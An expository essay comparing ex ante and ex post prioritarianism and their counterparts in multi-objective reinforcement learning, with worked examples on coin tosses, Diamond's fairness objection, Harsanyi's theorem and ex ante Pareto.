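# Ex ante and ex post prioritarianism for agents with stochastic policies

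## What is the difference between favouring the worst-off in expected and in realised outcomes?

Prioritarianism is the ethical view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is. When the results of a choice depend on chance, it is less clear who is worse off, because a person can have poor expectations beforehand or end up with little afterwards. Ex ante prioritarianism gives priority to people with worse expectations, and ex post prioritarianism gives priority to people with worse results. The two can rank the same options in opposite orders. This disagreement belongs to moral philosophy and welfare economics, but it has an exact counterpart in reinforcement learning, where software agents learn from numerical rewards. These agents act under uncertainty and may choose at random.

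### Well-being numbers and the priority function

Derek Parfit named the view in a 1991 lecture. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) starts from a case of Thomas Nagel's, in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. Moving to the suburbs would help the healthy child a great deal, while moving to the city would give the second child a somewhat smaller benefit. Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, even though the benefit is smaller.

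Parfit describes such choices with figures. In one outcome A is at 20 and B at 10; in the other A is at 25 and B at 9. The figures are rough, but each extra unit must be a benefit of about the same size, whoever receives it, so a rise from 99 to 100 does a person about as much good as a rise from 9 to 10. The figures therefore can't be sums of money, because extra money usually does a poor person more good than a rich one. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of benefits, can favour the poor for that reason alone. On the priority view, the worse-off person's benefit counts for more even when the two benefits are equally large, so utility has what Parfit calls "diminishing marginal moral importance".

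Gustafsson (2021), in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*, writes the value of an outcome as the sum over persons of f(vᵢ), where vᵢ is the well-being of person i and f is a priority function. This function is strictly increasing, so more well-being always adds value, and strictly concave, so each further unit adds less than the one before. If f is the square root, for example, a rise in well-being from 0 to 1 adds 1, from 1 to 2 adds about 0.41, and from 99 to 100 adds about 0.05. If f were a straight line, the sum would rank outcomes as utilitarianism does.

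The priority view leaves open how steeply the weights should fall, and Parfit says that we must use our judgement. With his own figures, the choice of weights can reverse the ranking of two outcomes. With the square root, (20, 10) scores 7.63 and (25, 9) scores 8.00, so A's gain of five outweighs B's loss of one. With f(v) = −1/v, which is also increasing and concave for positive v, the scores are −0.150 and −0.151, so the first outcome ranks slightly higher.

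### Two places for the expectation

A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. Writing E for the expectation, the average weighted by probability, the two ways of extending the formula to prospects are:

**Ex ante rule:** Σᵢ f(E[vᵢ])

**Ex post rule:** E[Σᵢ f(vᵢ)]

The ex ante rule applies f to each person's expected well-being and adds up the results. The ex post rule applies f to each person's well-being in each possible outcome, adds up the results for each outcome, and then averages over outcomes. As Gustafsson remarks, the rules differ only in where they apply f.

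Writers disagree about which rule should be called prioritarianism. McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, gives the ex post formula as the standard definition among philosophers, then argues for a more general one. The economists Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out both formulas and find that applied work is divided between them.

When outcomes depend on chance, it also matters how well-being is measured. McCarthy distinguishes two ways of fixing the unit. A "natural" measure comes from judgements about which of two gains is larger. The von Neumann–Morgenstern measure, named after the founders of expected utility theory, comes from comparisons of gambles. If a sure level b is exactly as good for a person as a fair coin flip between a and c, then b lies halfway between a and c by definition. The two measures may disagree. Suppose the second is a strictly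 concave function of the first. An ex post rule that applies this function to the natural measure is then adding up von Neumann–Morgenstern values, so the same ranking is prioritarian by the first measure and utilitarian by the second. Recent writers on risk have mostly adopted the von Neumann–Morgenstern measure, on which a prospect with higher expected well-being is by definition better for the person. In reinforcement learning, the designer chooses the measure, well or badly, by writing down the rewards.

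### The same two rules for a learning agent

The standard model in reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. At each step the agent observes the state and takes an action, and the environment then returns a reward and moves to a new state. The agent acts according to a rule called its policy, which can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action, so that the agent itself may randomise.

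Policies and rewards can both be Markovian, in slightly different senses. A policy is Markovian if the agent's choice depends only on the current state; a history-dependent policy may also use earlier states, actions and rewards. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) defines a reward as Markovian if it does not depend on which states the agent passed through before. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) formally defines a Markovian reward as a function of one state and one action, and a general non-Markovian reward as a function of the whole sequence of states and actions so far. For example, a reward of one point for every meal delivered is Markovian, but a reward of one point for a person's first meal and half a point for the second is non-Markovian unless the state includes how many meals that person has had.

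In the ordinary problem, the reward is a single number and the agent maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. Some optimal policy is then both Markovian and deterministic, so the agent needs neither memory nor randomisation. This is no longer guaranteed when the objective gives priority to the worst-off.

To represent several people, a designer replaces the single reward with a vector. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning usually treat the components as goals such as speed and energy use, but each component can equally represent a person. In *It's a matter of timescale*, Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026) model a company that rosters three employees over 30 days on tasks with different levels of toxic exposure, with one reward component for each employee's dose. The return vector is the sum of the reward vectors in one run, and it is random because two runs of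 the same policy can turn out differently. In a short run without discounting, component i is the total that person i receives, and it can serve as vᵢ.

A welfare function u then turns a vector into a single score, and there are two standard ways to apply it. Scalarised expected return (SER), u(E[G]), averages the return vector G over runs and then applies u. Expected scalarised return (ESR), E[u(G)], applies u to the return vector from each run and then averages the scores. If u is the sum of f over the components, SER is the ex ante rule and ESR is the ex post rule.

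*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) treats SER as the standard formulation and gives an example where using ESR instead reverses the choice between two policies. One policy's expected return is one and a half times the other's in both objectives, but its scalarised return is zero in every run, so it is better under SER and worse under ESR. The two criteria also call for different kinds of policy. *AETDICE* (Kim, Suh et al., 2026) shows that under SER a stochastic policy can beat every deterministic one, while under ESR the best action generally depends on what each component has already accumulated.

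Mertens and colleagues describe a third option, which is to apply u to the reward vector at every step and add up the results. For a prioritarian this changes who counts as worse off. Parfit separates people who are worse off at the time from people who are worse off in their lives as a whole, and a rule that works step by step favours the first group. SER and ESR both look at totals over a run, so someone who starts badly and finishes well is not badly off by either criterion. (The welfare function in the roster example is S-shaped, incidentally, and so is not a priority function, which has to be concave throughout.)

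The expectation in SER and ESR covers everything that can vary from run to run: the starting state, the environment's transitions and the agent's own random choices. Both criteria give the same score to a coin toss by the agent and one by the environment if the two lead to the same return vectors with the same probabilities. The difference is that a designer can choose the agent's probabilities but usually has to accept the environment's.

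### Three policies

Suppose an agent has one hour to help Ann and Bob. If it spends the whole hour on one of them, that person gets 1 and the other gets 0. If it divides the hour, switching between them wastes some time and each gets 0.4. Policy A always helps Ann, policy B tosses a fair coin to decide whom to help, and policy C always divides the hour. The scores below use the square root as f.

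| Policy | Return vector (Ann, Bob) | Expected return vector | Ex ante rule (SER) | Ex post rule (ESR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) for certain | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with probability ½ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.414 | 1 |
| C | (0.4, 0.4) for certain | (0.4, 0.4) | 1.265 | 1.265 |

For policy B, the ex ante rule adds the square roots of each person's expected half unit, giving √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.414. The ex post rule adds the square roots within each outcome of the coin toss, then averages the totals. However the coin lands, one person has 1 and the other has 0, so each total is 1 and so is the average. The ex ante rule therefore ranks B first, while the ex post rule ranks C first. The ex post rule also ranks A and B equally, even though only B gives Bob a chance of getting the unit. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this feature in a closely related case.

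Whether the rules agree depends on how wasteful dividing the hour is. Suppose C gives each person s instead of 0.4, so that it scores 2√s under both rules. The coin scores 1.414 ex ante and 1 ex post, so C beats it ex ante when s is above 0.5 and ex post when s is above 0.25. Between those values, the ex ante rule favours the coin and the ex post rule favours dividing. Above 0.5 both rules favour dividing, and below 0.25 both favour the coin, though always helping Ann would do just as well ex post.

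The conflict can also arise without waste. Mongin and Pivato report an example by Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico in which total well-being is always 4. One prospect gives (3, 1) for certain, and the other gives (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability. With the square root, the gamble scores higher ex ante (2.83 against 2.73), but the sure prospect scores higher ex post (2.73 against 2.00).

### Why the scores come apart

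The gap between the rules is an instance of Jensen's inequality. For any concave f and any uncertain quantity v,

f(E[v]) ≥ E[f(v)].

On a graph, a straight line between two points on a concave curve lies below the curve. The average of f over two outcomes is a point on that line, and f of the average outcome is the point on the curve directly above it. Under policy B, Ann's expected outcome is half a unit. Applying f to that expected outcome gives 0.707, while averaging f over her possible outcomes gives 0.5. The difference is 0.207 for Ann and the same for Bob, which adds up to the 0.414 difference between B's two scores.

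Since the inequality holds for each person, no policy scores higher ex post than ex ante. The scores are equal in two cases. The first is when f is linear, which removes the priority and leaves a plain sum. Kim and colleagues also note that a linear welfare function can be interchanged with the expectation. The second case is when no person's total depends on chance, as with A and C. This can hold even in a random environment, provided each person's total is always the same.

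The gap is small when risks are modest. For a smooth f, it is roughly −½ f″(E[v]) · Var(v) per person, where f″ measures the curvature of f (negative for a concave function) and Var(v) is the variance of that person's total. A coin flip between 0.4 and 0.6 has the same expectation as one between 0 and 1, but when f is the square root, the gap is less than 0.004 for the first and 0.207 for the second. The choice of rule therefore matters most when a few random events decide most of what a person gets.

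The two rules can disagree even when only one person is affected, so the disagreement doesn't depend on inequality between people. If Ann were alone, a sure 0.4 would score 0.632 under both rules, while a fair coin flip between 0 and 1 would score 0.707 ex ante and 0.5 ex post. Gustafsson uses a similar one-person case to show that the ex post rule can rank a safe option above a gamble with higher expected wellbeing.

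### Linked fates

A further policy, D, tosses a coin between (1, 1) and (0, 0), so Ann and Bob win or lose together, whereas under B exactly one of them wins. D has the same scores as B. Its ex ante score is 2√0.5 = 1.414, and its ex post score is the average of 2 and 0, which is 1.

This result doesn't depend on the particular numbers. The ex ante rule uses only each person's expectation, which is one half in all four places. The ex post rule uses each person's full probabilities, but E[Σᵢ f(vᵢ)] equals Σᵢ E[f(vᵢ)] because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Each term depends only on one person's own probabilities, so the correlation between Ann's and Bob's outcomes doesn't affect the total.

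McCarthy uses this indifference, in a pair of lotteries from the economist Roger Myerson, to distinguish the priority view from egalitarianism about outcomes. Under the general principle, which he calls Anteriority, two lotteries are equally good if each person faces the same prospect in both. An egalitarian who values equal outcomes will reject this principle, since D guarantees equality and B guarantees inequality. *Equality versus Priority* (Broome 2015) likewise describes two alternatives that prioritarians must call equally good and egalitarians must not.

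On the priority view, a benefit to Ann matters more because her own level is low, whatever Bob's level is. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitudes, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Mongin and Pivato call both rules egalitarian, but in the looser sense that a concave f favours more equal distributions of a fixed total.

In the technical literature, "ex post" can also refer to rules that do depend on whether people's fates are linked. *Fair Prophets* (Dütting, Feldman and Molina, 2026) uses "ex ante" and "ex post" for the same two positions of the expectation, but its welfare function is a power mean. The square-root version averages the square roots of people's well-being and then squares the result. The squaring doesn't affect rankings when outcomes are certain, or when prospects are ranked ex ante, because it is then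 the last step. Ex post, it happens inside the expectation, so B scores 0.25 and D scores 0.5. An agent trained to maximise the ex post score would accept a lower chance of success for each of Ann and Bob in exchange for having them succeed or fail together.

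## Should an agent toss a coin when only one person can be helped?

The ex post rule is indifferent between always helping Ann and tossing a coin between her and Bob. Diamond (1967) objected to this kind of indifference in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on John Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Harsanyi had assumed in 1955 that individuals and society rank prospects as expected utility theory requires, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is. These assumptions imply that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities, with no priority function applied to them.

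Diamond's counterexample has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. A planner can give the good to the first person outright or give each of them an even chance. The results are equally good whoever gets it, so Harsanyi's axioms imply that the two policies are equally good. Diamond disagreed because only the lottery gives the second person "a fair shake". *Inequality and Uncertainty* (Adler and Sanchirico 2006), which rejects his conclusion, reports that he accepted the disputed axiom for individuals. In his view, an individual can reasonably care only about how things end up, but society also has an interest in how it makes the choice.

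A court has made the same judgement. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, cite the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped to put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge held that drawing lots was the fairest way to select the victims, since it puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. Guarding against partiality is a good reason for a lottery whenever the person choosing might be biased or corrupt, even if expectations don't matter in themselves. Diamond's case is a better test of whether they do, because nobody in it abuses their discretion.

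As in the earlier example, the ex ante rule favors the toss. This time the good is indivisible, so sharing is not an option.

### Why the preference conflicts with independence

The conflict takes three steps.

1. Giving the good to Ann and giving it to Bob are equally good, because their claims are equal.
2. Mix each of these options, at probability one half, with a third prospect in which Ann gets the good. By independence, the two mixtures are also equally good.
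3. Mixing "Ann gets it" with "Ann gets it" just gives the good to Ann. Mixing "Bob gets it" with "Ann gets it" is a fair toss. The outright award and the toss are therefore equally good.

A weaker principle is enough to produce the same result. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, call the preference for the lottery "Diamond Fairness" and show that it violates State Dominance, which implies that two options are equally good if they lead to equally good outcomes in every state of the world.

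| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | Ann gets the good | Bob gets the good |
| Outright award | Ann gets the good | Ann gets the good |

The outcomes are identical on heads and equally good on tails, so State Dominance implies that the options are equally good, without any calculation of expected value. The argument therefore also applies under some well-known alternatives to expected utility theory. Rank-dependent utility theory, for example, breaks independence by letting a cautious person give extra weight to bad results, but it still satisfies State Dominance. Applied to social choices, it rules out Diamond's preference, as expected utility theory does.

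Adler and Sanchirico show where the ex ante rule departs from these principles. If Ann gets the good on heads, the ex ante rule with the square root scores giving it to Bob on tails at 1.414 and giving it to Ann on tails at 1. If Bob gets the good on heads, these scores swap. The rule's ranking of the two outcomes on tails therefore depends on what would have happened on heads.

They also point out that the ex ante rule is a hybrid. It satisfies independence when evaluating each person's prospects by expected well-being, but violates it when combining those values across people. Its defenders therefore can't rely on general doubts about expected utility theory. They need a reason why the axiom should apply to individuals and not to society. Diamond's reason was the fairness of the process, but equal expectations are a poor guide to fairness. In an example that Adler and Sanchirico adapt from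 the philosopher John Broome, a planner can give the good to the shorter of two people, or commission genealogical research and give it to whichever of them has less Jewish ancestry. If nobody can predict the result of the research, the second policy gives both people equal expectations, so the ex ante rule scores it the same as a coin toss, even though it is plainly no fairer than choosing the shorter person.

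### Lotteries that nature has already run

According to Epstein and Segal, Harsanyi rejected the idea that lotteries promote fairness in his 1975 reply. He added that artificial lotteries would be superfluous even if they did, because accidents of birth and life history already distribute advantages at random. He saw no reason to think an official lottery fairer than this "great biological lottery". One of his examples is a genetic engineering programme that reassigns people's genes at random, which few people would think morally better than leaving everyone's genes alone.

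Epstein and Segal accept the verdict on this example but explain it differently. Before birth, when nobody has any genes yet, the best way to assign them is at random, which is how it happens naturally. After birth, people no longer have equal claims to the best genes, so there is no unfairness for another lottery to correct. They add, following Amartya Sen, that a utilitarian would have to be indifferent to the reshuffle, which is also counterintuitive.

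In another of their cases, one of two people must go to war, and they differ only in that one has green eyes and the other blue. Always drafting the green-eyed person looks arbitrary, but viewed from before birth, chance determines who will have green eyes. Epstein and Segal reply that their theory requires randomness but not artificial randomness. Whether the draft still needs a lottery depends on whether society is still indifferent about whom to send, which their theory does not settle.

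The question has a more definite answer in reinforcement learning, because SER takes expectations from the start of a run. Suppose the agent starts next to Ann in half of runs and next to Bob in the other half. A deterministic policy of helping whoever is nearer then gives each of them an expectation of one half and scores 1.414, the same as a coin toss. If the agent always starts next to Ann, the same policy scores 1, and the agent has to randomise to do better. So whether the agent needs to toss a coin can depend on how much randomness the designer has included before its first action.

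Harsanyi's own position keeps independence. Its drawback is that it implies always helping Ann is as good as giving Bob a chance, which people often deny.

### Unfairness as part of the outcome

Broome also keeps independence, but he agrees with Diamond that the toss is better. In work from 1984 and 1991, he proposed counting unfairness as part of the outcome. If Ann is given the good and Bob never had a chance, the outcome includes a wrong that is absent when Ann wins a fair lottery. "Ann gets the good" therefore describes two outcomes. The toss leads to a better outcome than giving Ann the good outright, whether the coin lands heads or tails, so State Dominance supports tossing.

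On this view the ex post rule can also favour a toss. If unfair treatment lowers an outcome's value by d, the outright award scores 1 − d and the toss scores 1. With d = 0.1, the outright award scores 0.9, which is the square root of 0.81, so the toss would still be better if it made the good smaller, provided that the winner received more than 0.81.

Broome (1984), in *Selecting people randomly*, argues that a utilitarian approach to random selection is inadequate, and he treats fairness as a separate consideration. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as holding that people with equal claims get perfect fairness if they all receive the same amount, even if that amount is nothing. Destroying the good would then be perfectly fair, so fairness can't be all that matters. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, argues that when one can save either five people or one, a coin toss is the only fair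 procedure, but one should save the five without tossing because the greater good overrides fairness.

The ex ante rule gives a different answer. Let each life count as 1, and let the agent save the five with probability p and the one with probability 1 − p. With the square root, the score is 5√p + √(1 − p). This is 5 for saving the five outright and 4.24 for a fair coin, but it peaks at about 5.10 when p is 25/26. The agent would let five people die in one run out of 26 so that the sixth has a chance. (The result owes a good deal to the square root, which is infinitely steep at zero. With f(v) = √(1 + v), which is also a priority function, the ex ante rule saves the five outright.)

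Redescribing outcomes has its own problems. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, repeats a difficulty that Broome had noticed. Whether an outcome is unfair may depend on what happens in other states, so unfairness may not be a property of the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that outcomes need careful description, but say this doesn't settle how to redescribe them or whether anyone can do so without contradiction. For a learning agent, the score of a run would have to depend on the agent's action probabilities as well as its actions.

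### Social welfare without independence

Epstein and Segal accept Diamond's judgement and give up independence for society, though they keep it for individuals. They replace it with two conditions on any prospects p and q that are equally good for society. Under the first, mixture symmetry, reversing the odds makes no difference. For example, a one-third chance of p and a two-thirds chance of q is as good as a two-thirds chance of p and a one-third chance of q. Under the second, randomisation preference, an even lottery between p and q is strictly better than either if someone prefers p and someone else prefers q.

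Together with continuity and a Pareto condition, these imply that social welfare is a quadratic function of people's expected utilities. For two people, one of their examples is

W = λ(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where λ is at least 0 and less than 1. Giving the good to Ann scores λ, while a fair toss scores (1 + λ)/2, which is always higher. As λ approaches 1, W approaches the square of total utility and the ranking becomes utilitarian.

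Epstein and Segal's axioms support the toss, but they do not support the ex ante rule in general. With the square root as the priority function, the rule satisfies randomisation preference but fails mixture symmetry. Expectations of (1, 0) and (0.25, 0.25) both score 1. A two-thirds chance of the first prospect and a one-third chance of the second gives expectations of (0.75, 0.083) and a score of 1.155, while the reversed odds give (0.5, 0.167) and 1.115. A quadratic priority function such as f(v) = v − v²/4 would pass the test, as long as well-being stays between 0 and 2. An ex ante prioritarian who relies on these axioms has to accept this restriction on f, and it is not obvious why a prioritarian should.

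They also give up the idea that only what can still happen should affect a choice. Otherwise, their planner would want to toss the coin again after it landed.

### Fairness and chances as things people care about

Karni treats fairness as part of individual preferences. In his model, people care about the procedures that allocate goods, and Harsanyi's axioms apply to lotteries over those procedures. He illustrates this with a story from Mark Machina. A mother has one ticket to Disney World and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She can toss a coin in another room and announce the winner, or toss it in front of them. Each child has the same chance either way, but she may well prefer the open toss, because children who don't see a toss know only that their mother gave the ticket to one of them.

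To allow this preference, Karni gives up the reduction of compound lotteries, the principle that only the final probabilities matter in a lottery with several stages. A person's utility can then be a curved function of the chances within a procedure. In his worked example, Ann's counterpart has utility √p, where p is her chance, and Bob's has utility √(1 − p). The sum of the two is highest when p is one half.

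The ex ante rule gives the same formula for Diamond's case, but here the curve describes people's own attitudes to procedures, and the planner simply adds their utilities. If people didn't care about procedures and their utilities were linear in the chances, the sum would be 1 for every p and the planner would have no reason to toss. SER cannot represent the mother's preference, because it gives the same score to any two policies with the same expected return vector, whether or not anyone sees the toss.

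People can also care about the chances of others. Karni imagines three patients who need one kidney and two lotteries that each give patient A a 40 per cent chance. The first gives B the remaining 60 per cent and C no chance, while the second gives B and C 30 per cent each. On Epstein and Segal's model, A should be indifferent between the two. Karni thinks A might prefer the second because it is more even and therefore fairer.

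Bradley and Stefánsson also allow individuals to depart from expected utility theory. They describe Diamond's preference with two quantities. The certainty equivalent, c, is the sure amount that is as good for a person as her chance in the lottery. The equality equivalent, e, is the amount that, if everyone had it, would be as good overall as giving the whole good to one person. If people have the same attitude to risk, and society prefers whatever gives everyone better prospects, then the toss is better exactly when e is less than c. For the ex ante rule with the square root, c is 0.5 and e is 0.25.

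Aversion to risk makes a half chance worth less, which weakens the case for a toss. Rank-dependent theory allows a half chance to be worth only a quarter of the full good. Two half chances are then worth half as much as one certain benefit, and a planner would toss only if she disliked inequality enough to accept the loss. Bradley and Stefánsson instead treat chances as goods in their own right, with diminishing marginal value, so a half chance of a kidney is worth more than half as much as the kidney. On their view, even a utilitarian should toss. They argue that the same assumption explains why people commonly dislike gambles with unknown odds, which gives it independent support.

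Their theory abandons expected well-being as the measure of a prospect's value to the person who faces it. They accept the awkward consequence that, if chances are worth more to some people than to others, a utilitarian planner should sometimes give better odds to people who are keener on risk. They still regard equal lotteries as a sensible default, because planners seldom have the necessary information and biased lotteries would encourage people to become less cautious.

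### The price of the toss

Suppose that, unlike in Diamond's case, tossing the coin uses up some of the good, so the winner gets x, whereas Ann would get 1 for certain without a toss. If the coin is tossed, each person expects x/2, and with the square root the ex ante score is 2√(x/2) = √(2x). This is greater than 1, the score for giving the good to Ann, whenever x is greater than 0.5. An agent that maximises SER would therefore toss for a benefit of 0.51 rather than give Ann a certain 1, wasting 49 per cent of the good. Under the ex post rule, the toss scores 0.714 and giving Ann the good outright scores 1.

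The ex ante rule permits more waste when there are more candidates. An equal lottery among n people scores √(nx), so it beats the outright award when x is greater than 1/n. With ten candidates, the lottery scores higher even if it wastes almost nine-tenths of the good.

These figures assume that people start with nothing. The next table gives the threshold for two people who start at other levels, or when the priority function has a different curve.

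| Priority function | Level both people start from | Toss is better when x exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| v^0.9 | 0 | 0.93 |
| √v | 0 | 0.50 |
| v^0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| √v | 1 | 0.91 |
| √v | 10 | 0.99 |

The amount of good that an ex ante prioritarian agent would give up to toss a coin falls quickly once people have something to begin with, and a designer could keep it small by choosing an f that is only slightly concave. But it stays above zero whenever f is strictly concave. A toss that loses none of the good then scores strictly higher than the outright award, so a toss that loses a little can still score higher.

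The ex ante rule also calls for lotteries when the possible benefits are unequal. If Ann would gain 1 and Bob only 0.5, both from zero, the best lottery under the square-root function gives Ann a two-thirds chance and Bob one-third, although helping Ann is better on both utilitarian and prioritarian grounds. Diamond's judgement concerns equally good outcomes, and someone could accept it but toss a coin only to break ties. It is evidence for giving Bob a chance when doing so makes the outcome no worse, but much weaker evidence for the rate at which the ex ante rule trades benefits against chances.

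### Worse whatever happens

A coin toss for a benefit of 0.51 ends in (0.51, 0) or (0, 0.51). Anyone who treats people impartially will rank both below (1, 0), and the agent can work this out before it tosses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives a version of State Dominance that covers such cases, on which one prospect is better than another if its outcome is better in every state. The ex ante rule violates this too. The violation is more troubling than the one in Diamond's case, where the outcomes were equally good.

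Adler rejects the ex ante rule on this ground in his 2012 book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution*. *Matthew D. Adler*, Voorhoeve's review of the book, illustrates the argument with Arthur and Bob, who can each have a well-being of 0.8 for certain or face a 50-50 gamble in which one gets 1 and the other slightly more than 0.6, say 0.61. The gamble gives each man an expected well-being of 0.805, so an ex ante rule that sums the square roots of expected well-being ranks it higher (1.794 against 1.789). But whoever wins, the square roots of their actual well-being sum to only 1.781, against 1.789 for the sure option. The sure option also stochastically dominates the gamble, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any level of moral value and more likely to reach some. Adler considers it a basic requirement of rationality that a planner who knows which option she would prefer with full information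 should choose it now. Voorhoeve finds this plausible here, but notes that the reasoning doesn't extend to choices where the better option depends on the state of the world.

Defenders of the toss can reply that comparing outcomes leaves out people's chances, which matter to them. Stefánsson, in *In defence of Pigou-Dalton for chances*, describes two people who are alike except that Ahmed has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the year and Bogart about 67 per cent. A planner can raise one of these chances by ten percentage points. Stefánsson would help Ahmed, because Bogart is already more likely to survive and so has a weaker claim. Adler similarly appeals to the strength of people's claims to defend priority for those with low well-being. Stefánsson accepts that his principle violates State Dominance, but argues that there is independent reason to reject State Dominance for social choices,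 because it prevents a planner from properly respecting people's preferences. He acknowledges that some philosophers think the lottery is no better even when it has no downside.

Stefánsson's principle is deliberately weak. It compares equal improvements in people's chances, and the fairness principle he derives from it does not cover cases where one outcome is even slightly better. The ex ante rule goes much further, as another of his cases shows. A planner can either rescue a trapped miner, who will otherwise die and if rescued would have a 98 per cent chance of avoiding a fatal accident, or pay for safety measures that raise the same chance for 100 other miners from 98 to 98.98 per cent. Both options prevent 0.98 deaths in expectation, so the ex post rule is indifferent. Stefánsson favours the rescue, relying on a further assumption about adding up small benefits. If the ex ante rule takes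 the square root of each person's expected value, and each life has a value of 1, it favours the rescue by 0.99 to 0.49. It would do so until the safety measures covered more than 200 miners and prevented about twice as many expected deaths as the rescue.

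## Can favouring the worst-off in realised outcomes leave everyone with worse prospects?

The ex post rule never ranks an option first if another has a better outcome in every state. Its main difficulty is that it can favour an option that gives everyone lower expected well-being than another available option. In the choice between Ann and Bob, for example, each has an expected well-being of 0.5 under the coin toss and gets 0.4 if the agent divides the hour, but the ex post rule ranks dividing the hour first.

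This violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that an agent should not choose a prospect if another available one gives everyone a higher expectation. The ex ante rule satisfies the principle in any single choice, because raising everyone's expectation raises every term in its sum. (Sequences of choices cause it trouble of a similar kind.)

### A safe option that is worse for everyone

Gustafsson proves that the ex post rule violates the principle for any priority function, using a choice that affects only one person, Alice. Suppose she can have either a well-being of 1 for certain or an even chance of 1.6 or 0.5, which has an expectation of 1.05. With the square root as the priority function, the gamble scores (1.265 + 0.707)/2 = 0.986 and the certain option scores 1, so the ex post rule picks the option with the lower expectation.

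The general proof starts from the shape of f. Because f is strictly concave, falling from 1 by some amount δ subtracts more than rising by δ adds. The difference leaves room for a slightly larger gain, so for a small enough positive ε,

f(1) − f(1 − δ) > f(1 + δ + ε) − f(1).

Rearranging gives f(1) > ½f(1 + δ + ε) + ½f(1 − δ). A certain 1 therefore scores higher than an even gamble between 1 + δ + ε and 1 − δ, although the gamble's expectation is 1 + ε/2. If f is nearly linear, ε has to be tiny. With the square root and δ = 0.5, the inequality holds for any ε below about 0.17, so the rule can rank a certain 1 above a gamble with an expectation of almost 1.09.

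Suppose that a thousand people each face Alice's gamble. The certain option scores 1,000 and the gamble 986, so the ex post rule ranks the certain option higher, although it gives each of them a lower expectation. The scores are the same whether each person has a separate coin toss or one toss decides for everyone, but the ex post rule is much harder to defend with a single toss. With separate tosses, about half the people will end up at 0.5 and half at 1.6, which gives a prioritarian an ordinary reason to prefer 1 for everyone. With a single toss, everyone ends up at the same level however the coin lands, and nobody does badly so that someone else can do well.

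### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism, which Diamond attacked, rests on a theorem that makes some conflict of this kind unavoidable. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves combines expected utility theory for individuals and for society with a strong form of ex ante Pareto, under which a prospect that is at least as good as another for everyone is at least as good overall, and is better overall if it is also better for someone. The expected sum of individuals' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, on suitably chosen scales, can then represent the overall ranking.

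A simple case shows why overall value cannot be a curved function of a person's utility. On a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, a sure ½ is exactly as good for Alice as an even chance of 0 and 1. If the choice affects nobody else, the Pareto condition makes the two options equally good overall. By expected utility theory for society, the overall value of Alice having ½ must then be the average of the overall values of her having 0 and having 1. The same holds for any other pair of levels, so overall value rises in a straight line with Alice's utility. If Ann and Bob each have an even chance of winning, the Pareto condition also makes a lottery in which they win or lose together as good as one in which exactly one of them wins, which rules out any interaction between their levels. Overall value is therefore a weighted sum of people's utilities, with equal weights if the ranking is impartial.

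Anyone who measures well-being on this scale can therefore keep only two of three principles: expected utility theory for society, ex ante Pareto and priority for the worse off. Utilitarians give up priority, ex post prioritarians give up ex ante Pareto, and ex ante prioritarians give up expected utility theory for society.

Dropping independence would not avoid the choice. The gamble gives Arthur and Bob higher expected wellbeing, but State Dominance alone favours the sure 0.8 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that such cases exist for every priority function. Adler and Sanchirico show that the problem extends beyond prioritarianism, because any social welfare function that gives weight to equity will, when applied ex post, conflict with ex ante Pareto in some cases. They accept the conflict and keep the ex post approach.

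### When the agreement depends on ignorance

In their example, Janet and John start out equally well off. An uncertain policy would give 900 units of well-being to one of them, with equal chances, and a certain policy would give 400 to each. Each expects 450 from the uncertain policy, so both prefer it out of self-interest. If they start from zero and f is the square root, the uncertain policy scores 30 and the certain one 40.

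Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* that a planner may override expectations in cases like this. If she knew who was going to win, she would choose the sure option whoever it was, so she should choose it now, as in Adler's argument about Arthur and Bob. Janet and John agree to the gamble only because neither knows who will lose, and with full information the loser would object.

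Their practical example is a 2009 decision about mammograms by the US Preventive Services Task Force. In choices like this, one option has slightly lower expected value for each person but greatly improves the outcome for whoever would end up worst off. Suppose that without a precaution, 99 people out of 100 will end up at 100 and one person, nobody knows who, will end up at 0. With the precaution, everyone gets 98.5. The precaution lowers each person's expectation from 99 to 98.5 but raises the ex post score from 990 to 992.5, whoever the unlucky person would have been.

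The argument won't persuade a utilitarian, who would choose the uncertain policy for Janet and John with or without full information, because 900 is more than 800. Greaves notes that Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve need an equity condition to derive the conflict with ex ante Pareto. Their argument gives people who already accept priority for the worse-off a good reason to reject ex ante Pareto when someone is certain to lose.

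Mongin (2017) also denies that unanimous preference is enough, because people may agree for different reasons. Two people may both favour a bet because each is confident of winning it, and Mongin calls such agreement spurious. Janet and John accept the same odds, so their agreement is not spurious in this way, but they hope for opposite results.

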